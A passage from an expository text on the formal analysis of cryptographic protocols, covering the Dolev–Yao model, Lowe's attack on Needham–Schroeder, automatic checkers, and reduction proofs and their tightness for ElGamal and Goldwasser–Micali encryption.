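$Z$ intercepts the message from $A$, replaces the sender's name with his own and sends $(Z, E_B(M), B)$ to $B$. $B$ follows the protocol and returns the receipt $E_Z(M)$ to $Z$, the apparent sender. $Z$ decrypts it and reads the secret $M$ without attacking the encryption.

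The repair is to put the sender's name inside the encryption. Write $MA$ for the text $M$ followed by the name $A$:

$$A \to B:\ (A,\ E_B(MA),\ B) \qquad\qquad B \to A:\ (B,\ E_A(MB),\ A).$$

If $Z$ changes the name on the envelope, $B$ decrypts the text, finds the name $A$ where it expects $Z$, and doesn't reply. Dolev and Yao prove that nothing else $Z$ can do will work either.

A cautious designer might now add another layer of encryption:

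$$A \to B:\ (A,\ E_B(E_B(M)A),\ B) \qquad\qquad B \to A:\ (B,\ E_A(E_A(M)B),\ A).$$

This version is insecure. The attack takes two conversations between $Z$ and $A$:

1. $Z$ captures the receipt $E_A(E_A(M)B)$. Write $P$ for the part inside the outer layer, $E_A(M)B$, so that $Z$ holds $E_A(P)$.
2. $Z$ writes to $A$ under his own name. He adds $Z$ to the end of $E_A(P)$, encrypts the result with $A$'s public operation and sends $E_A(E_A(P)Z)$.
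3. $A$ removes the outer layer, checks that the name is $Z$, removes the inner layer and sends back a receipt for $P$, which is $E_Z(E_Z(P)A)$.
4. $Z$ decrypts this, gets $P$, deletes the name $B$ from the end and is left with $E_A(M)$.
5. $Z$ starts again with $E_A(M)$ in place of $E_A(P)$. This time the receipt is $E_Z(E_Z(M)A)$, and $Z$ reads $M$.

$Z$ gives his real name throughout, so checking names doesn't help. With two layers of encryption, $Z$ can attach his own name to a ciphertext that he cannot read, whereas with one layer the name sits beside $M$ itself, and he would have to know $M$ already to add his. The extra layer also makes $A$ decrypt twice for each receipt, and $Z$ needs that second decryption.

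### Strings that cancel

Dolev and Yao turn the search for such attacks into a question about strings of symbols. Operations act from right to left, as in ordinary function notation. In the plain receipt protocol, $B$ answers a message from $X$ by applying $E_X D_B$: it decrypts with its own key, then encrypts for $X$. When $Z$ puts his own name on the envelope, $B$ applies $E_Z D_B$ to the stolen text $E_B(M)$, and $Z$ finishes with $D_Z$:

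$$D_Z\; E_Z D_B\; E_B\, M = M.$$

$D_B$ cancels $E_B$, then $D_Z$ cancels $E_Z$, and only $M$ remains.

In a cascade protocol, users build messages only by encrypting and decrypting. $Z$ can apply three kinds of operation to any text he holds. He can apply every user's $E$ and his own $D_Z$ directly. For any users $A$ and $B$, he can apply the operations $B$ uses to reply to $A$, by sending $B$ the text under $A$'s name and intercepting the answer. If the protocol has three or more messages, he can also apply the operations $A$ uses on $B$'s replies, by waiting until $A$ starts a conversation with $B$ and substituting his own text for a reply. This last power is a worst-case assumption, because $A$ may never start one. A protocol is insecure if some sequence of these operations reduces a message between two honest users to $M$.

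There are infinitely many sequences to consider, but Dolev and Yao prove that two simple conditions settle the matter. After all possible cancelling within each step, a cascade protocol is secure if and only if

1. the first message contains at least one encryption, $E_X$ or $E_Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are the two users, and
2. nobody, in working out a later message, applies their own $D$ without also applying their own $E$.

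A protocol needs both conditions. If the first message contains no encryption, the sender can only have applied $D_X$, which anybody can undo with the public $E_X$. If $B$'s reply contains $D_B$ but not $E_B$, $Z$ can send $B$ a text with a layer of $B$'s encryption and get it back without that layer. The reply may add other operations, but these can only be $E_Z$ and further copies of $D_B$. $Z$ removes $E_Z$ with his private key and cancels the copies of $D_B$ with $B$'s public key. Since every user follows the same protocol, $A$ will also remove layers of $A$'s encryption, so $Z$ can take off one layer at a time until he reaches $M$.

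Proving that the conditions are enough takes more work. The main step is to show that if each reply meets the second condition, so does every string that $Z$ can assemble from the replies. Even after cancellation, any such string that contains $D_B$ for an honest user $B$ also contains $E_B$. $Z$ therefore cannot make a string that contains $D_B$ but no $E_B$, which he would need to strip $B$'s encryption from $M$.

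The theorem therefore gives a decision procedure. A designer simplifies each step of the protocol and checks the results once for a $D$ without its matching $E$. In the plain receipt protocol, the reply $E_X D_B$ fails because it contains $D_B$ without $E_B$.

Dolev and Yao applied their results to a scheme that Diffie and Hellman had suggested for authentication, in which $A$ sends $E_B(D_A(M))$ and $B$ answers $E_A(D_B(M))$. To reply to a user $X$, $B$ applies $E_X D_B E_X D_B$ to the string it received, because it first recovers $M$ and then does to it what $A$ did. This sequence contains $D_B$ without $E_B$. $Z$ forwards the first message under his own name, receives $E_Z D_B E_Z D_A M$, and recovers $M$ by applying $D_Z$, $E_B$, $D_Z$ and $E_A$ in that order. The attack works only if $B$ accepts any string as a message, since the string $B$ recovers, $E_Z D_A M$, is gibberish. If $B$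 can recognise a sensible message, the scheme is no longer a cascade protocol and the theorem doesn't apply.

A second theorem shows that no cascade protocol can provide receipts of this kind securely. If the receiver can read $M$ and the sender could recover $M$ from the replies alone, the protocol is insecure. To send such receipts securely, users need some operation beyond encrypting and decrypting, such as adding names to messages.

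To cover names, Dolev and Yao add an operation $i_X$ that attaches the name $X$ to a message and an operation $d_X$ that checks for $X$ and removes it, so $d_X i_X = 1$. If $d_X$ is applied to a message with any other name, the conversation stops. In the one-layer protocol with names, the first message is $E_B\, i_A M$, and $B$ replies to a user $W$ by applying $E_W\, i_B\, d_W D_B$ to the message received.

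The proof that this protocol is secure starts from the shortest possible attack on the first message. This attack must use $D_B$, and $Z$ can get $D_B$ applied only through one of $B$'s replies. If the envelope carries any name except $A$, the check fails. If it carries $A$, the reply is $E_A\, i_B M$, the ordinary receipt, which $Z$ could have captured from the network. A shorter attack therefore exists, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. The same argument covers attacks that begin with the receipt.

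Dolev and Yao give an algorithm for protocols with names in general that takes at most on the order of $n^8$ steps, where $n$ is the total length of the protocol's strings. Doubling that length multiplies the bound by 256, but the algorithm always finishes. This depends on the rules being simple, since they only cancel neighbouring symbols and never create new ones. With arbitrary rules for rewriting strings, no algorithm can always tell whether one string can become another.

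Dolev and Yao also considered an "impatient" saboteur, who starts conversations but never waits for anyone to contact him. Against him, only the receiver's replies in a cascade protocol have to meet the second condition. A protocol may be safe from the impatient saboteur and still fail against one who can wait.

### What automatic checkers add

Practical protocols use random numbers, signatures and temporary keys, and their goals include authentication as well as secrecy. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (Cortier and Kremer, 2017) explains how later researchers extended the model to handle these. The extended models represent messages as nested expressions and the adversary's abilities as rules of inference. For example, an adversary who has a ciphertext and its key can derive the plaintext, and one who has two messages can join them. The adversary can use these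 rules any number of times, but can never derive a plaintext from its ciphertext without the key.

In this richer language, once a protocol may run any number of times, no program can correctly decide for every protocol whether a secret stays secret. Cortier and Kremer prove this using the Post correspondence problem, which starts with a list of pairs of words, such as (a, ab) and (bb, b). The task is to find a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, in which the first words joined together spell the same text as the second words joined together. In this example, the two pairs in order give abb both ways. No program can tell for every list whether a solution exists.

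Cortier and Kremer turn any such list into a protocol. A user gives out the listed pairs encrypted. Whenever it receives an encrypted pair, it sends back one encrypted extension for each listed pair, with that pair added to the end. It also sends a secret that only someone holding an encrypted pair with two identical halves can unlock. The adversary cannot read the pairs, but he can keep sending them back to make them longer, and he can get the secret exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that always decided secrecy correctly would therefore also decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

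Limiting the number of runs, or sessions, makes secrecy decidable. Programs can then find attacks efficiently, though in practice they can handle only two or three sessions in reasonable time. If such a program finds no attack, there may still be one that needs one more session.

ProVerif, a checker by Bruno Blanchet, puts no limit on the number of sessions. According to Blanchet's *Modeling and Verifying Security Protocols with the Applied Pi Calculus and ProVerif*, it can prove secrecy, authentication and certain kinds of indistinguishability. It translates the adversary's abilities and the protocol's steps into statements of the form "if the adversary has these messages, he can get that one". In the plain receipt protocol, $B$'s behaviour becomes "if the adversary has $E_B(x)$, he can get $E_Z(x)$", for every $x$. ProVerif then looks for a chain of such statements that ends with the adversary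 holding the secret.

The translation does not record how often each step happens, so the adversary in ProVerif's version can do everything a real one could and sometimes more. In an example from Cortier and Kremer, a user publishes two random numbers encrypted under one key, decrypts a single message of the adversary's choice, and reveals a secret to anyone who shows both numbers. The real adversary can learn only one of the numbers, but in the translated version he can ask for a decryption twice, so ProVerif reports an attack that cannot happen.

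When ProVerif declares a protocol secure, "it really is", according to Baelde's course slides *Protocol Equivalences* (2019), but it may also report a false attack or run forever. According to *Automatic Verification of Correspondences* (2008), a paper on ProVerif's method, it rarely fails to terminate. The method has trouble with protocols that keep a value secret and later reveal it, but in the paper's experiments it proved every correct protocol.

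Tamarin, another widely used checker, works backwards from a situation in which the protocol has failed. It works out what must have happened just before, and what before that, until it reaches either a possible beginning or a contradiction. This search may also go on forever. The user can then choose which branch to pursue, or prove an intermediate result that closes off some branches.

Dolev and Yao's algorithm always gives the right answer for a narrow family of protocols. ProVerif and Tamarin accept a far larger family but may give no answer. A successful proof from either of them covers every adversary the model allows, for any number of sessions. However, it covers only the protocol as described to the program, and people have broken protocols in practice that were proven secure.

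### The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol

The best-known success of this approach concerns one of the protocols that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. Its purpose is to let two users, $A$ and $B$, make sure that they are talking to each other. Four of its seven messages only fetch public keys from a server. The other three are

$$\begin{aligned}
1.\quad & A \to B:\ E_B(N_A, A)\\
2.\quad & B \to A:\ E_A(N_A, N_B)\\
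3.\quad & A \to B:\ E_B(N_B).
\end{aligned}$$

$N_A$ and $N_B$ are nonces, fresh random numbers that serve as challenges. $A$ sends $N_A$ and its own name to $B$. Only $B$ can decrypt this message, so when $N_A$ comes back, $A$ concludes that $B$ has answered. $B$'s reply also contains $N_B$, which only $A$ can read, so when $N_B$ comes back, $B$ concludes that $A$ is present. They can then use the two nonces as shared secrets to show who sent later messages.

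Needham and Schroeder didn't claim to have proved any of this. They ended their paper by warning that such protocols are "prone to extremely subtle errors that are unlikely to be detected in normal operation", and called for methods of verifying them.

*A Logic of Authentication*, which Needham himself wrote with Burrows and Abadi (1989), gives one such method. It sets out rules for what the participants in a protocol are entitled to believe. If you believe that only you and Joe know a key, you should believe that a message encrypted under that key came from Joe. If the message also depends on a number you have just made up, Joe must have sent it recently. The analyst rewrites each message as a statement of what its sender believes, lists the initial assumptions and derives what the parties believe at the end.

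The method found real faults. For example, it showed that the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol relies on each user assuming that the other's public key is fresh from the server. Otherwise an intruder could replay an old message containing a key that has since been compromised. Given this assumption, the analysis shows that $A$ and $B$ know each other's public keys and share two secrets, and that each believes the other accepts the secret it supplied.

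Burrows and colleagues said that they allowed for hostile intruders but made no attempt to deal with an untrustworthy participant, or with the unauthorised release of secrets that Dolev and Yao had studied. The omission affects the third message, which contains only $N_B$. In the rewritten version, $A$ also states that $A$ and $B$ share $N_A$ as a secret. Burrows and colleagues justified such additions by arguing that $A$ wouldn't have sent the message without believing this.

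### Lowe's attack

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, found a case in which $A$ sends the third message while believing something else. Suppose that $A$ starts a perfectly ordinary conversation with $Z$, who is a registered user and also a crook. $Z$ uses it to run a second conversation with $B$ while pretending to be $A$:

1. $A$ sends $Z$ the opening message, $E_Z(N_A, A)$.
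2. $Z$ decrypts it, encrypts the contents again for $B$ and sends $E_B(N_A, A)$ in $A$'s name.
3. $B$ replies to $A$ with $E_A(N_A, N_B)$. $Z$ intercepts this but cannot read it.
4. $Z$ passes it to $A$ unchanged, as his own reply. It has exactly the form that $A$ expects.
5. $A$ decrypts it and returns the second number to $Z$ as $E_Z(N_B)$.
6. $Z$ now knows $N_B$ and sends $B$ the final message, $E_B(N_B)$.

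$B$ has completed the protocol and believes that it is talking to $A$, although $A$ has never tried to contact $B$. $Z$ also knows both numbers that were supposed to be secret. Lowe points out that if $B$ is a bank that accepts these numbers as proof of identity, $Z$ can send it an order in $A$'s name to transfer £1,000 from $A$'s account to $Z$'s.

The trick resembles Dolev and Yao's attack on the two-layer protocol, because $A$ decrypts for $Z$ a text not meant for $Z$. It also needs $A$ to contact $Z$, whereas Dolev and Yao's impatient saboteur doesn't wait to be contacted.

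Lowe's repair adds one name. In the second message, $B$ includes its own:

$$B \to A:\ E_A(N_A, N_B, B).$$

If $Z$ now passes this on as his own reply, $A$ finds the name $B$ where it expects $Z$ and stops. $Z$ cannot change the name, because he cannot decrypt the message. Putting a name inside the encryption also made Dolev and Yao's plain receipt protocol secure. In 1995 Lowe could only conjecture that the repaired protocol was safe.

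The next year, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe used a program that checks whether everything a system can do is allowed by a specification. He modeled one user who starts conversations, one who answers them, and an intruder who can do anything a Dolev–Yao adversary can. The specification required that $B$ finish a run with $A$ only if $A$ has started one with $B$. The program found the attack above on the original protocol, as a sequence of eight events after which $B$ accepts, and found no violation in the repaired protocol.

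That result covered only one run by each honest user, so it did not rule out attacks that use more runs or more users. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small one. Suppose that $Z$ poses as $A$ to $B$ in the repaired protocol. $Z$ has to return $N_B$, which he cannot read, so he must get $A$ to decrypt $B$'s reply in some other run. But the reply contains $B$'s name, and $A$ will accept it only in a run that $A$ started with $B$, so $B$'s belief is correct.

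Lowe's proof assumes that the intruder cannot guess keys, that honest users keep their keys secret, and that nobody can alter an encrypted message without the key. The last assumption fails for some ways of applying a cipher to long messages, because they let an intruder cut one encrypted message into several smaller ones that are still valid. Lowe noted that his proof doesn't hold for these methods.

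### The assumption that changed

Lowe observed that the protocol had stood for 17 years before anyone broke it, and he described the proof by Burrows and colleagues as incorrect. Needham disagreed, and Paulson, who knew him, remembers that he was "jolly annoyed", as were other senior researchers. The 1978 paper said that each user has a secure environment to compute in, and that its protocols were for users "that choose to communicate securely". Paulson takes this to mean that the intruder controls the network but isn't one of the users. Lowe's attack is impossible for such an intruder, because it requires an honest user to start a conversation with him.

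Lowe dropped the assumption that every registered user is honest. His attack didn't refute Needham and Schroeder's claim, which covered a smaller class of adversaries. Calling the 1989 proof incorrect is also a little harsh, since it explicitly excluded dishonest participants. But nothing in its logic warned later users of the protocol that the conclusion depended on the participants' honesty.

Dolev and Yao had made the saboteur a legitimate user in 1983, so researchers could have tested against the stronger adversary for most of those 17 years. Dolev and Yao's algorithm couldn't have found the attack, because it doesn't handle messages that combine two random numbers. Cortier and Kremer think it debatable whether Lowe's discovery should count as an attack on the protocol as published. But they have no doubt that protocol designers should now assume a legitimate user may be dishonest, because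 computers run malicious software and people connect to dishonest servers after clicking on a fraudulent link.

The same kind of failure has since appeared in a commercial system. Cortier and Kremer report that in 2008 Armando and colleagues built a formal model of Google's single sign-on, which lets a person log in once and then use several services. The team found that when a user logged in to a dishonest service, that service could impersonate the user at another. Google's protocol no longer has the flaw.

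## Proof by reduction, against an adversary with limited computing power

Lowe's proof, like every proof in the Dolev–Yao model, assumes encryption that nobody can break. No public-key cipher meets that assumption, because enough computing power would break any of them. To replace the assumption with something true of real ciphers, cryptographers first had to decide what a codebreaker with limited computing power must be unable to do. In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali explained why it isn't enough that he cannot recover the message, and proposed a stronger requirement.

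### What a ciphertext can give away

Goldwasser and Micali wanted people to be able to play cards by telephone. Encrypting a card is not enough if the other player can still learn its suit, even without learning which card it is. A function that is hard to reverse may still leak this kind of partial information.

With discrete logarithms, for example, recovering a secret exponent from a published number seems to be very hard when the modulus is large, but anyone can tell whether the exponent is odd or even. Modulo 11, the squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and only the even powers of 2 are squares. In the earlier example of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange, the published numbers were 8 and 5, so the secret exponent for 8 is odd (it was 3) and the one for 5 is even (it was 4). Testing for squares modulo a prime is quick even when the prime has hundreds of digits.

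Any public-key cipher that always encrypts a message the same way has a simpler leak. An eavesdropper who expects "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the intercepted ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random, so that each message has a great many possible ciphertexts.

Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The receiver chooses two large primes, keeps them secret, and publishes their product $n$ and a number $y$ that is not a square modulo either prime. To send a 0, the sender picks a random $x$ and sends $x^2 \bmod n$. To send a 1, the sender sends $yx^2 \bmod n$. With the primes 7 and 11, $n$ is 77 and $y$ can be 6. A 0 then becomes 4 if $x = 2$ and 25 if $x = 5$, and a 1 becomes 24 or 73. The receiver divides by 7 and looks at the remainder. A square leaves 1, 2 or 4, whereas 24 and 73 both leave 3. Nobody knows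 a fast way to tell the two cases apart for large $n$ without the primes. The scheme makes messages much longer, because each bit becomes a number about as long as $n$.

### The two-message game

The new requirement is a game between the adversary and a referee:

1. The referee generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$.
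3. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the adversary's advantage is

$$\Pr[\text{the guess is right}] - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

An advantage of one half means that the adversary always wins. A scheme is secure in this sense if every adversary with feasible computing power has a negligible advantage. Goldwasser and Micali used the same idea but divided the adversary's work between a "message-finder" and a "line-tapper".

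The adversary chooses the messages, so nobody has to guess which messages people will send or how likely each one is. If no feasible adversary can find a pair that it can tell apart, the scheme protects one-word answers as well as press releases. The two messages must have equal length because a ciphertext normally shows roughly how long its message is. Because the adversary can also encrypt anything it likes with the public key, cryptographers call a scheme that passes this test secure against chosen-plaintext attack. A cipher that always encrypts a message in the same way fails, with an advantage of one half.

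An eavesdropper usually wants to learn a fact about one message, and Goldwasser and Micali proved that passing the game is enough to protect against this. Suppose the eavesdropper wants to know the suit of an encrypted card. Without the ciphertext, his best guess is right a quarter of the time. If the scheme passes the game, seeing the ciphertext improves that chance by only a negligible amount, and the same is true of any other fact about any other kind of message. They call this property semantic security, and it is the equivalent of Shannon's perfect secrecy for an adversary with limited computing power.

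The proof shows how to use an eavesdropper who does better to win the game. If a ciphertext helps him guess the suit, his answers must depend on which card was encrypted. There must then be two cards for which he gives a certain answer with noticeably different frequency. An adversary can find such a pair by experiment and choose it in step 2.

### ElGamal encryption

ElGamal encryption, from the mid-1980s, turns Diffie and Hellman's key exchange into a cipher. Its security proof is short enough to give in full.

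Everyone knows a large prime modulus and a base $g$. The powers of $g$ form a set $G$ with $q$ members, where $q$ is also prime. The receiver picks a secret exponent $x$ and publishes $h = g^x$. To send a message $m$, which must be a member of $G$, the sender picks a fresh random exponent $r$ and sends two numbers:

$$(c_1, c_2) = (g^r,\ m\,h^r).$$

The receiver computes $c_1^x = g^{rx} = h^r$ and divides $c_2$ by it to recover $m$.

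With modulus 11 and base 4, $G$ is the set $\{1, 3, 4, 5, 9\}$ and $q$ is 5. If the secret $x$ is 3, the public key is $h = 4^3 = 64 \equiv 9 \pmod{11}$. To send the message 5 with $r = 2$, the sender computes $c_1 = 4^2 \equiv 5$ and $h^r = 9^2 \equiv 4$, then $c_2 = 5 \times 4 \equiv 9$, so the ciphertext is $(5, 9)$. The receiver computes $5^3 = 125 \equiv 4$ and divides 9 by 4 modulo 11 to recover the message, 5.

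The scheme uses $h^r$ to disguise the message. An eavesdropper sees $g^x$ and $g^r$ but not $g^{xr}$, and the scheme is secure only if $g^{xr}$ looks random to him. The decisional Diffie–Hellman problem makes this precise. A solver receives three members of $G$,

$$(g^x,\ g^r,\ Z),$$

with $x$ and $r$ random. In the real case, $Z$ is $g^{xr}$. In the random case, $Z$ is a member of $G$ chosen at random with no connection to the other two. The solver has to say which case it faces. Its advantage is the probability that it says "real" in the real case minus the probability that it says "real" in the random case. A solver that guesses blindly says "real" equally often in both, so its advantage is zero. The hardness assumption is that no feasible solver has more than a negligible advantage.

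This assumption fails for the base 2 used in the original key exchange. Anyone can see whether $x$ and $r$ are even, so a solver can check whether the exponent of $Z$ has the same parity as $xr$. It always does in the real case but only half the time in the random case, which gives the solver an advantage of one half. The base 4 avoids the problem because all its powers are squares. Messages have to belong to $G$ for a similar reason. If 2 were allowed as a message, an eavesdropper could tell its encryption from that of 5, because multiplying by the square $h^r$ doesn't change whether a number is a square.

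### The proof

Let $A$ be any adversary at all in the two-message game against ElGamal, and call its advantage $\varepsilon$. The proof doesn't look inside $A$ or suppose anything about its method. It builds a solver $D$ for the Diffie–Hellman problem, which plays the referee's part and uses $A$ as a component:

1. $D$ receives $(h, Y, Z)$ and wants to know whether $Z$ is real or random.
2. $D$ gives $h$ to $A$ as the public key.
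3. $A$ chooses $m_0$ and $m_1$.
4. $D$ tosses a coin to choose $m_i$ and gives $A$ the ciphertext $(Y,\ m_i Z)$.
5. $A$ guesses. If the guess is right, $D$ says "real", and otherwise it says "random".

In the real case, $h = g^x$, $Y = g^r$ and $Z = g^{xr} = h^r$, so $(Y, m_i Z)$ is exactly what an honest sender would produce for $m_i$ with the random exponent $r$. $A$ is therefore playing the ordinary game and guesses correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, so $D$ outputs "real" with the same probability.

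In the random case, $Z$ is equally likely to be any member of $G$. Multiplying by a fixed message only rearranges the members of $G$, so $m_i Z$ is also equally likely to be any of them, whether $m_i$ is $m_0$ or $m_1$. $Z$ acts as a one-time pad, so the ciphertext contains no information about the coin toss, and even an adversary with unlimited computing power would guess correctly exactly half the time. $D$ therefore outputs "real" with probability $\tfrac12$.

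The advantage of $D$ is the difference,

$$\left(\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\right) - \tfrac12 = \varepsilon,$$

which is the same as the advantage of $A$. $D$ does everything that $A$ does, plus a coin toss and a multiplication. So if a feasible attack on ElGamal existed, a feasible solution to the Diffie–Hellman problem would exist too, with the same advantage and almost the same effort. Since the hardness assumption rules out the solution, it also rules out the attack.

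This is a reduction, and it gives the designer what Shannon asked for, a bound that covers attacks nobody has thought of. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026), a survey of security proofs that computers can check, reports that researchers have verified the security of ElGamal in this sense with CryptHOL. CryptHOL is a library for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Errors in the reasoning are therefore unlikely, but the proof covers only an adversary who has the public key and one ciphertext.

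### An adversary who can ask for decryptions

Dolev and Yao's saboteur could sometimes get honest users to decrypt things for him, but the adversary in the two-message game has no such help. Cryptographers model this help as a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the adversary can request the decryption of any ciphertext, both before and after it receives the one from the referee. The only exception is the referee's ciphertext, since decrypting it would let the adversary win trivially.

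ElGamal fails against this adversary in one step. Suppose the referee's ciphertext is $(c_1, c_2) = (g^r, m_i h^r)$. The adversary picks a member $t$ of $G$ other than 1 and asks for the decryption of

$$(c_1,\ t\,c_2) = (g^r,\ (t\,m_i)\,h^r).$$

This is a different ciphertext, so the request is allowed. It is a valid encryption of $t m_i$, so the adversary receives $t m_i$ and divides by $t$ to get $m_i$. The adversary therefore always wins without solving any hard problem.

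In the small example, the ciphertext of 5 was $(5, 9)$. Multiplying the second number by 3 gives 27, which is 5 modulo 11, so the adversary submits $(5, 5)$. The receiver decrypts this to 4. Dividing 4 by 3 modulo 11 gives 5, the secret message.

The proof was correct, and the attack doesn't contradict it. When $D$ plays the referee, it receives $h$ as part of its problem and doesn't know $x$, so it couldn't answer any decryption request, and the argument fails once the adversary can make such requests. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, list four parts of a security proof: the description of the protocol, the definition of the adversary, the assumptions and the proof itself. Here the scheme and the hardness assumption stayed the same, and changing the adversary was enough to break the scheme.

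The attack works for the same reason as the one on Shannon's pad for "yes" and "no", where an enemy could reverse the answer without reading it. With ElGamal, anyone can multiply a hidden message by a known number. An adversary that had to stop asking for decryptions before the ciphertext arrived couldn't use this trick, because it would have nothing to multiply. A scheme can resist the full attack if its ciphertexts include a check that fails when anyone alters them, so that the receiver refuses to decrypt them. Efficient schemes of this kind have been proved secure under reasonable assumptions.

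### How much a reduction loses

Goldwasser and Micali stated their results asymptotically. Each scheme has a size, such as the length of its primes, and they claimed that the effort needed for a successful attack grows faster than any fixed power of that size. Because this describes only a rate of growth, it doesn't establish whether a key of any particular length is long enough.

Concrete security deals with actual running times and chances of success. According to Barthe, a concrete reduction turns every attacker with a given running time and chance of success into a solver, and bounds the attacker's chance of success in terms of the solver's and the solver's running time in terms of the attacker's. The reduction is tight if the two running times are close and so are the two chances of success. The proof for ElGamal is about as tight as a reduction can be.

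Goldwasser and Micali's own proof is looser. Suppose a line-tapper outputs 1 noticeably more often for encryptions of one message than for encryptions of another. The first message can be changed into the second one bit at a time, and if this takes 1,000 changes, at least one change must account for at least a thousandth of the difference. The solver finds such a change by sampling, which gives it two messages that differ in a single bit. It encrypts the bits they share and puts the number it has to classify as a square or non-square in the remaining position. The line-tapper's output then indicates which of the two the number is more likely to be. After an allowance for sampling errors, the solver's edge over blind guessing is the original difference divided by five times the message length. For a message of 1,000 bits and a difference of 1%, the edge is two in a million.

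Such losses weaken the guarantee. Suppose that solving a problem takes at least $2^{128}$ steps, and that a reduction turns any attack costing $T$ steps into a solution costing $2^{40}\,T$. Then

$$2^{40}\,T \ge 2^{128}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \ge 2^{88}.$$

A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about ten trillion years for $2^{128}$ steps but only about ten years for $2^{88}$. The proof doesn't rule out an attack that takes $2^{88}$ steps, though it doesn't show that one exists. A designer who wants a guarantee of $2^{128}$ steps from this reduction has to start from a problem that takes $2^{168}$ steps to solve. In the groups where solving the problem takes about $\sqrt{q}$ steps, that means increasing $q$ from about 256 bits to 336, which makes keys longer and slows every encryption.

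### Whether the loss matters

Since the early 2000s, Koblitz and Menezes have criticised how cryptographers interpret reduction proofs, and their 2006 paper *Another Look at "Provable Security". II* is entirely about how to interpret them. They argue that a proof with a large tightness gap may give a guarantee that is meaningless for the key sizes people use. In *Another look at tightness II* (2017), Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues complain that leading researchers often take the problem less seriously than it deserves, even for protocols of practical importance.

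A designer who keeps the usual key size despite a loose proof can reply that the loss may come from the proof and not from the system. ElGamal with many users shows how this can happen. Suppose the adversary sees $N$ public keys and chooses which user to attack. The simplest reduction uses $h$ as one randomly chosen user's key and generates the other keys itself. The adversary picks that user with probability $1/N$, and otherwise the solver can only guess, so the solver's advantage is $\varepsilon/N$. With $2^{40}$ users, the loss is a factor of $2^{40}$.

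A better reduction loses nothing. The solver gives user $j$ the key $h\,g^{s_j}$, where $s_j$ is a random number that it remembers. Whichever user the adversary picks, the solver sends the ciphertext

$$(Y,\ m_i\,Z\,Y^{s_j}).$$

This is a correct encryption of $m_i$ under that user's key if $Z$ is real, and it hides $m_i$ completely if $Z$ is random. The solver's advantage is $\varepsilon$ for any number of users. ElGamal is the same in both proofs, so the loss of $2^{40}$ never corresponded to an attack.

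In other systems the loss reflects a real attack. Suppose $2^{40}$ people use a shared-key cipher with 128-bit keys, and each begins by encrypting the same standard greeting in the same way. An attacker collects all these ciphertexts, about 18 terabytes at 16 bytes each, then encrypts the greeting under guessed keys and looks up each result in the collection. Each guess matches one of the users with probability $2^{40}/2^{128}$, so the attacker can expect to find somebody's key after about $2^{88}$ guesses. The reduction that guesses which user the adversary will attack also gives $2^{88}$, which is accurate in this case.

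A loose proof alone doesn't show which of these situations a designer is in. It does exclude attacks that need very little computation, since even a reduction that loses $2^{40}$ would be impossible for a scheme that one multiplication can break. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs are useful for excluding kinds of attack, so that testers can concentrate on others. But if somebody advertises a system with a proven strength of $2^{128}$, and the proof only supports $2^{88}$, the only evidence for the remaining factor of $2^{40}$ is that nobody has found an attack.

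### Back to unbreakable encryption

The Dolev–Yao model treats a ciphertext as a sealed box, so the intruder can't multiply one part of it by 3. A real intruder can do this to an ElGamal ciphertext, so a Dolev–Yao proof doesn't cover this attack on a protocol run with ElGamal encryption.

Backes and Schunter (2006), in *From Absence of Certain Vulnerabilities towards Security Proofs*, made this complaint about the model in general. Its adversary can do only what a fixed list of rules allows, so they doubted that a proof in the model should count as a proof of security against every attack. One of their examples concerns RSA, a public-key cipher that in its plain form encrypts $m$ as $m^e \bmod n$. If an eavesdropper sees the ciphertexts of two messages that are related in a simple known way, he can compute both. With $e = 3$ and the messages $m$ and $m + 1$, the ciphertexts are $a = m^3$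 and $b = (m+1)^3$, and modulo $n$

$$\frac{b + 2a - 1}{b - a + 2} = \frac{3m(m^2+m+1)}{3(m^2+m+1)} = m.$$

Only ordinary arithmetic on public numbers is needed, but the rules don't include arithmetic.

Their main example is a protocol that one person proved secure and another then broke. A customer sends out a shopping agent, a program that visits a series of shops and collects an offer from each. Every shop encrypts its offer for the customer and signs it together with a scrambled digest of the previous offer and the name of the next shop. This chain of signed offers was supposed to prevent a dishonest shop from changing earlier offers without the customer noticing. A researcher verified this property in a Dolev–Yao model with the proof assistant Isabelle.

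In the attack, a dishonest shop takes the chain it has received, cuts it off at an earlier, honest shop and sends that shop an agent of its own carrying the shortened chain. The honest shop makes and signs a new offer, naming whichever next shop the dishonest one wants. The dishonest shop can repeat this until it likes the results, then paste the new offers into the customer's agent and send it on. This requires no broken encryption or forged signatures, because the honest shops did sign the offers, but they made them to the dishonest shop's agent instead of the customer's.

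The proof missed the attack because the adversary in its model couldn't send out agents. Backes and Schunter blame the Dolev–Yao approach for this, although they accept that adding one rule to the model would have revealed the attack. The example is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, since Dolev and Yao's own saboteur could start conversations with anyone.

The adversary in the Isabelle model had less power than that. Arithmetic poses a more basic problem, because no one can list every computation that might help an attacker.

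*Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) describes a cryptographic library, a set of commands that protocols can call to encrypt, sign or generate nonces. The library has two versions with the same commands. In the ideal version, a trusted machine keeps a database. A command to encrypt adds an entry that points to the message and the key, and a user can open the entry only if the database shows that he has the key. This is close to Dolev and Yao's sealed box, and there are no numbers for an adversary to multiply. The real version uses actual encryption and signatures and sends the results over a network, where the adversary may do any feasible computation on them.

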